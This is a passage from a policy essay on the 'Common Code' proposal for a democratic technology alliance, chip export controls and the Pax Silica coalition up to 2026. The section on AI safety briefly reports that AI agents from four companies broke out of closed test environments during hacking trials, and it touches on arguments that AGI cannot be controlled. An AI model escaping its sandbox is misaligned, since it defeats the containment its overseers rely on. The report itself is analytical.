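Rasser and colleagues had already accepted some of this, since they wanted democracies to set an example at home with legal and ethical frameworks for surveillance technology. Wang and her coauthors also wanted Washington to work with like-minded governments on export controls and technical standards, two of the alliance's main tasks. The disagreement is mostly about order. Wang and her coauthors wanted Congress to pass a strong data protection law and curb surveillance first, and Feldstein agreed that the United States could not lead credibly until it had settled its own policies. If the alliance waited for these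 reforms, Chinese companies would go on selling surveillance systems in the meantime. But the alliance would have trouble persuading anyone to follow its rules on facial recognition while its largest member had no national rules.

### Whether a small group does more good than harm

At the CNAS launch, Marietje Schaake raised two objections to the choice of members, besides her worry about splitting the EU. She wanted to choose members by their commitment to governing technology democratically, whereas "Common Code" also required broad technological capacity. She also thought a small group might agree quickly but lack the scale to have a global effect.

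These objections follow from what she saw as the main problem. She worried about authoritarian governments, but also about the private companies that had taken over public functions in democracies, from building critical infrastructure to deciding the limits of free speech. To regulate such companies, a coalition needs large markets and governments willing to pass laws, but not every member has to be good at quantum computing. Her model was the EU, where members agree on central principles and each country carries them out in its own way.

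In reply, Rasser pointed to the role for outside partners and the need for quick decisions, and Oya mentioned Southeast Asia as a region the group should consult even without admitting its governments. Neither reply fully answers the objection about scale, because partners without a vote could contribute to a project but would have little influence on rules they might later have to follow.

Feldstein made the same point about countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, which he called digital "swing states" because their choices could help or hinder China's expansion in their regions. A club of rich democracies would leave out the places where the competition was happening. Rasser later wrote in the Observer Research Foundation article that the alliance must not ignore the "Global South". The infrastructure funding in "Common Code" is probably a better answer than this assurance, because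 a government choosing a mobile network may care more about the price and the loan than about attending meetings.

The right size for an alliance depends on its task. Controls on chip-making equipment need only three countries, whereas common rules for data or online platforms become more valuable as more markets adopt them. "Common Code" gives the same ten governments responsibility for both security and democratic norms. Feldstein thought these two jobs would need groups with different structures, and doubted that one organisation could do both well.

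In their 2021 article *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism*, Webster and Sherman objected to technology blocs of any size. They argued that splitting the internet's infrastructure into separate networks would mean duplicating very complex supply chains, at great expense and with more carbon emissions. Cyberattacks and useful inventions would cross the divide anyway. Rivals that depended less on each other would also have less reason not to attack each other's power grids or other critical systems. Webster and Sherman expected clubs such as the D10 to give democracies some common ground at best, and thought these could just as easily become "diplomatic busywork". They were willing to restrict specific technologies for security reasons if governments kept other fields open.

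Rasser replied that a partial split had already happened because leaders in both Washington and Beijing wanted it. He thought an alliance might even limit the damage. If countries with most of the world's economic output and research spending offered common standards, China would have less to gain from building a separate system, and would isolate itself if it tried. This argument is reasonable for standards, which Chinese companies could adopt, but it does not work for export controls, which give those companies a reason to find or make substitutes.

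The claim that interdependence restrains rivals is also only partly right. China's tariff on Australian barley showed how a government can use trade to punish a partner. But a country that can hurt its partner through trade has an alternative to more dangerous forms of pressure, and doing so usually hurts it too. Rasser and colleagues called for "managed interdependence", which in principle is close to what *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* recommends. The two differ mainly on how many technologies a government should restrict, and on whether an organisation without China can keep the list short.

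China's government offered an alternative in September 2020, a month before "Common Code" appeared. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented a Global Initiative on Data Security, under which states would keep supply chains for digital products open and judge security risks on evidence. The initiative was a response to the American Clean Network, but its principles would also count against an alliance that treated suppliers differently by country. Cohen and Fontaine expected China and Russia to see a T-12 as a threat. They argued that the democracies would lose more by failing to cooperate, and Fontaine repeated at the CNAS launch that the fear of provoking autocracies was not a sufficient objection.

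### Would a democratic lead make AI safer?

The question of harm is more pressing when a coalition races for the lead in AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". It would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, developing AI quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use this advantage to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. The equipment controls resemble those in "Common Code", but Amodei had a much more powerful technology in mind.

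Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the strategy went against America's own security interests. He wrote that in a race with China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, "the only winners will be machines". He argued that nobody knew how to control such a system, so it would not matter which country built it first. He preferred national safety standards that would permit useful AI tools but stop companies from building systems they could not control.

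A lead would help if the coalition used it to slow down and test its systems, because a rival could not overtake it immediately. It would do harm if the effort to gain the lead made China hurry, or if American companies used up the advantage competing with each other. An agreement between governments on chip exports would not restrain that competition, so the coalition would also need common limits on its own developers.

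The dispute has continued along similar lines. In a later post, Tegmark divided the AI safety community into people who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and people who do not want to race. He wrote that the first camp typically regards superintelligence as inevitable and therefore wants its own side to build it. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, challenged that sense of inevitability. It argued that companies' constant predictions of AGI make the present course look unavoidable and essential to American dominance.

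In January 2026, Amodei turned to the dangers of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calling it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's social and political systems were mature enough for the power that AI would give them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work. But the doubt about political systems also applies to democracies, which makes the case for an entente harder to state simply.

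Events in 2026 gave Tegmark's side some support. That summer, according to Ben Hayum of CNAS, four companies (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) revealed that AI agents of theirs had broken out of closed test environments during trials of hacking skill. A longer lead over China would not in itself have prevented these escapes. But the companies disclosed them, and Human Rights Watch has found it exceptionally difficult to get information from Chinese technology companies or hold them accountable. Someone who expects accidents everywhere might still prefer that the most powerful systems be in countries where the public can learn about the accidents.

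Cohen and Fontaine allowed for a middle course in 2020. They wanted the T-12 to investigate AI safety among its members and thought it could also work cautiously with illiberal states on the subject. A coalition that controlled the best chips would have something to offer Beijing in return for limits on dangerous AI. The two strategies differ mainly over whether Beijing would accept such a deal and whether the coalition would accept the same limits.

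## What governments built from 2021 to 2026

Governments have not formed a technology alliance with the membership and remit that "Common Code" proposed. From 2021 they pursued parts of its agenda through separate bodies, and they reached their most consequential agreement, on chip-making equipment, without creating an organisation. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains that began in December 2025, has come closest in membership. Eight of the ten proposed countries and the EU have signed its declaration, but so have several governments that "Common Code" would have excluded.

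### The partial counterparts of 2021 to 2024

The United States and the EU set up a Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, eight months after "Common Code" appeared. Its ten working groups covered much of the paper's agenda, including technical standards, supply chains, export controls, investment screening and the misuse of technology against human rights. Officials on both sides later said contacts made there had helped them coordinate export controls on Russia quickly after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Through the council, the United States and the EU also set up an early-warning system for chip shortages and agreed to share information about chip subsidies.

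But the council was bilateral. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea had no seat, and France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands took part only through the EU. Ministers met for the sixth time in April 2024. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, the two sides negotiated over tariffs outside the council, and it became inactive.

The leaders of the Quad, which had no European members, created a working group on critical and emerging technology in March 2021 and published principles for the design, governance and use of technology that September. The group worked on open radio access networks, chip supply chains and standards. In July 2025 the four foreign ministers added an initiative on critical minerals. All four countries now belong to Pax Silica, which covers many of the same subjects.

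The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that Congress had created to advise it and the president, came closest to officially endorsing the alliance. In its final report of March 2021, the commission recommended an "Emerging Technology Coalition" of like-minded countries to work on standards, research and digital infrastructure. It also urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to align their licensing of advanced chip-making equipment and normally refuse sales to China. The commission closed that October, and no coalition of that name followed.

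Senator Mark Warner and colleagues from both parties introduced the Democracy Technology Partnership Act in March 2021, the same month the commission published its report. It would have created a State Department office for technology partnerships among democracies and a $5 billion fund for joint projects. The bill did not become law, but the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $500 million over five years for work with foreign governments on chips and secure telecommunications, a tenth of the amount proposed for the earlier bill's fund.

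The State Department built up its own expertise. In 2021, Secretary of State Antony Blinken asked his two deputies how to strengthen cyber and technology skills across the department, according to the American Institute of Physics, and a bureau for cyberspace and digital policy opened in 2022. Work on the democratic norms that "Common Code" called for went mostly to looser groups. In January 2023, the United States took the chair of the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, for the first time in the coalition's 12 years, according to the White House's *Advancing Technology for Democracy at Home and Abroad* (2023). In May 2024, the State Department was still promising a "rights-respecting" digital future and "digital solidarity" with partners in its *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024).

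Rasser adjusted his proposal as these bodies appeared. "Common Code" had called for a "technology alliance", but in 2021 he adopted the vocabulary of Cohen and Fontaine's T-12. In January he published "Networked", a paper on "techno-democratic statecraft" for Australia and the Quad. It applied his ideas to an existing group. His October article for the Observer Research Foundation still argued for an alliance, now partly to keep the new coalitions from working against each other.

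### How joint are the chip controls?

"Common Code" called for the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to align their export controls on chip-making equipment, with the rest of the alliance sharing the cost. This recommendation is the best test of the proposal, because all three governments later acted and their rules are public.

The United States acted first, in October 2022, when the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China and equipment to Chinese plants that made advanced chips. It also restricted the help Americans could give those plants. Most of the coordination with the Netherlands and Japan came afterwards, although the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the US controls as coordinated with both countries. Officials from the three countries reached an understanding in Washington in January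 2023 but published no text. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July, and the Dutch controls took effect in September.

Each government wrote its own law. The Dutch regulations, translated in CSIS's *Updated Dutch Export Controls*, require an export licence for machines that use certain technologies or meet a performance threshold. The Dutch government can still approve a sale, so controls that look aligned in law can still differ in practice. The other seven proposed members had no part in the agreement, and no fund compensated Dutch or Japanese companies for lost business.

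The arrangement was also less equal than the one proposed in "Common Code", which would have given each country a vote. In 2023 the United States extended its export rules to two older ASML lithography machines, although the company makes them in the Netherlands. The Dutch government responded in September 2024 by requiring its own licences for the same machines. This gave it back the right to decide on each sale and aligned the two countries' policies, according to Reuters' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024). However, the restriction it adopted was largely one the United States had chosen.

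In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to more foreign-made equipment, but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries whose own controls it considered adequate. South Korea, which "Common Code" had also proposed as a member, got no exemption. A month later the Biden administration published a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The top tier contained 18 American partners, including all nine countries that "Common Code" had proposed as members alongside the United States. The framework would have given the proposed members a common privilege that Washington could withdraw, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

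The dispute over equipment was still open in 2026. The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would tighten controls on a class of ASML machines, some of which China can still buy, and would create ways to press allies to follow American policy. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, agreed that sensitive technology should not reach military users but objected to "cooperation by force", according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. Washington had meanwhile approved the sale of some high-end Nvidia chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* (2026). Selling chips while withholding the machines that make them is defensible, and Khan and Flynn defended it in 2020, but the Dutch are harder to persuade when the chips are American and many of the machines are Dutch. In early December, Congress was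 considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to the Washington Sun.

The newest American rule hardly depends on allied agreement. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a US licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had rented such capacity abroad to use Nvidia chips that they could not import. The US government can apply the rule in other countries because it claims authority over American chip technology wherever the chips go. It is not yet clear whether any ally will adopt a matching rule.

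In February, G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi and so in a partner country, proposed a related system for continuously verifying where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The system could help Washington enforce its rules, but it is a customer's assurance to a supplier rather than a joint control.

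By late 2026, three countries restricted exports of the most important machines in overlapping ways, and the United States usually decided when to tighten the controls. Khan and Flynn were right that an agreement among three countries could work without a larger body. But Rasser and colleagues had a point about sharing the costs, since the Dutch objections are partly about who bears them.

### Pax Silica

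Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in Washington on December 12, 2025. The first signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Their *Pax Silica Declaration*, which does not name China, covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. They agreed to reduce "excessive dependencies", improve the security of investments and respond to overcapacity and dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices).

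The signatories accepted few obligations. Singapore's digital ministry called the declaration non-binding (MDDI, 2025). Its verbs, "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor", support that reading, and it contains no voting rules or penalties. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reports that when journalists asked in December what members would have to do, Helberg mentioned information sharing but gave few other details. The article also quotes an observer who thought Pax Silica looked like "a largely symbolic gesture".

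Helberg was more specific in a January talk, transcribed in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). He wanted members to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so that the United States would not integrate its supply chains with a country and then find a foreign military in control of that country's largest port. Members would also discuss dumping and limits on dependence. Private companies would run the projects. He said the group had roughly 76 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity, a figure that probably includes Taiwan, which takes part but has not signed.

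Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026 and India in February. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed in the spring. The Dutch had attended the first summit without signing, and waited until the EU was ready. In June the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) presented membership as a way to keep the country's leading role in chips. On June 25 the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed for the whole EU. Germany and Greece also signed that month, and Italy in July. Canada remains an observer, and France has not signed.

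In the debate about "Common Code", Marietje Schaake had feared that dealing with individual European governments would weaken the EU. But in its decision, the Netherlands, the country that mattered most to chipmaking, preferred to act with the EU, which is a good reason to involve the EU early.

Published counts of Pax Silica's members differ widely. In June Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) gave 22 signatories, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* gave 24 members, and Middle East AI News gave 35. The last figure is wrong because it counts the governments that signed a separate statement on AI, which Bahrain, for one, signed without joining Pax Silica. The smaller differences come mostly from when each count was made and whether it included the EU. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's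 Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, counted 25 signatories of the declaration by August. Counting the individual signatures, including Italy's, gives 26 countries and the EU, so the true total may be slightly higher.

The separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* commits its signatories to "a pro-growth regulatory environment" for AI, more joint research and easier flows of venture capital. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised this as a preference for growth over strict regulation. The statement contains no criticism of strict rules or request to repeal a law, but Helberg explained it much as MLex did, telling the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

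That same month the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The National. The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries, although members had promised in the declaration to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The US government may have had sound security reasons, but its order showed partners that the promise did little to constrain it.

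### The San Francisco Declaration

Ten governments went further on November 15, 2026, by signing the San Francisco Declaration at a meeting for Pax Silica's "founders". The signatories were the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India. The declaration sets out a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and proposes five working groups on subjects from supply chains to security, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The State Department called this "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

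This was real progress ten months after Helberg described the aim. "Common Code" had also called for agreement on which technologies are critical. But only five of the ten countries in that report signed, and neither the Netherlands nor the EU did. The definition of sensitive technology will be of limited use for controlling chip-making equipment because the Netherlands, where ASML is based, has not endorsed it.

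In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A separate project to verify cargo, beginning in Panama, could receive up to $50 million, but its public listing showed total funding of $0. Even the full $250 million would be a small fraction of the cost of one advanced chip plant.

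Beijing reacted much as Cohen and Fontaine had expected it to react to a democratic club, so dropping the word "democracy" had evidently not made the group look less hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten of forming "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain.

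### How Pax Silica differs from "Common Code"

| | Technology alliance in "Common Code" | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Test for members | Liberal democracy, large economy, broad technological capability, existing security ties | Something useful to contribute to the AI supply chain |
| Main aims | Resilient supply chains, export controls, digital infrastructure, standards and democratic norms | Resilient supply chains, investment, minerals, energy, protection of technology, growth-friendly AI policy |
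| Decisions | One vote per country, usually by consensus, with a small secretariat | No voting rules in the declaration; the US State Department leads |
| Binding force | No treaty | No treaty; a non-binding declaration |
| EU | Core member without a vote | Signatory |

Pax Silica differs most from the alliance proposed in "Common Code" in its test for members. Helberg calls it a "coalition of capable partners". He told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar, by signing the same document, had agreed that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies". According to the Atlantic Council, Japan and South Korea offer chipmaking, Australia offers minerals, and the Gulf states offer energy and capital. Leicht, in *Forging a Pax Silica*, saw a wider change in which the Trump administration bases alliances more on what countries can do for each other technologically and less on shared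 values.

This approach has clear advantages for supply chains, because a group limited to rich democracies would have to buy many minerals from outsiders. It works less well for democratic norms, the other half of the older agenda. Neither the declaration nor the AI statement contains rules on facial recognition, for example, and such rules would be difficult to negotiate in a group that includes Gulf monarchies and Kazakhstan.

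"Common Code" already included some items that the Atlantic Council found missing from Pax Silica, such as easier movement for skilled workers and common standards. The two designs are most alike in binding force, since neither relies on a treaty, but they distribute influence quite differently. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a "hub-and-spoke model", in which the United States adds bilateral agreements to the general declaration. This model is flexible and lets the United States use each partner's strengths, but partners have no vote to oppose American decisions they dislike.

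### Did the report influence any of this?

The case that "Common Code" influenced governments rests mostly on personal connections. "Common Code" thanks Ely Ratner and Jason Matheny for their comments, and both soon joined the Biden administration. Ratner became the assistant secretary of defence responsible for the Indo-Pacific, and Matheny advised the White House on technology and national security. Matheny had also served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence when it recommended its coalition. Eric Schmidt, whose philanthropic venture had paid for "Common Code", chaired the commission.

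These connections make it likely that people in government knew of the proposal, but they do not show that anyone acted on it. Someone who comments on a draft may not agree with it, and Matheny left the White House in mid-2022, before the October controls. At his confirmation hearing in January 2021, Blinken spoke of a contest between "techno-democracies" and "techno-autocracies", but those were Cohen and Fontaine's terms, not those of "Common Code". The Pax Silica Declaration and the AI statement credit no outside work, though diplomatic texts seldom do.

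The chip controls match the recommendations most closely, but they also have the most obvious other origins. The US government had already persuaded the Dutch government to stop one important sale to China in 2019. Khan and Flynn published a much more detailed plan for joint controls in 2020, and Saif Khan later worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department. The pandemic and the chip shortage of 2021 would have given governments enough reason to cooperate on supply chains even if CNAS had published nothing. At most, "Common Code" probably helped, along with the Tech 10 and T-12 proposals, to make a technology coalition a familiar idea in Washington.
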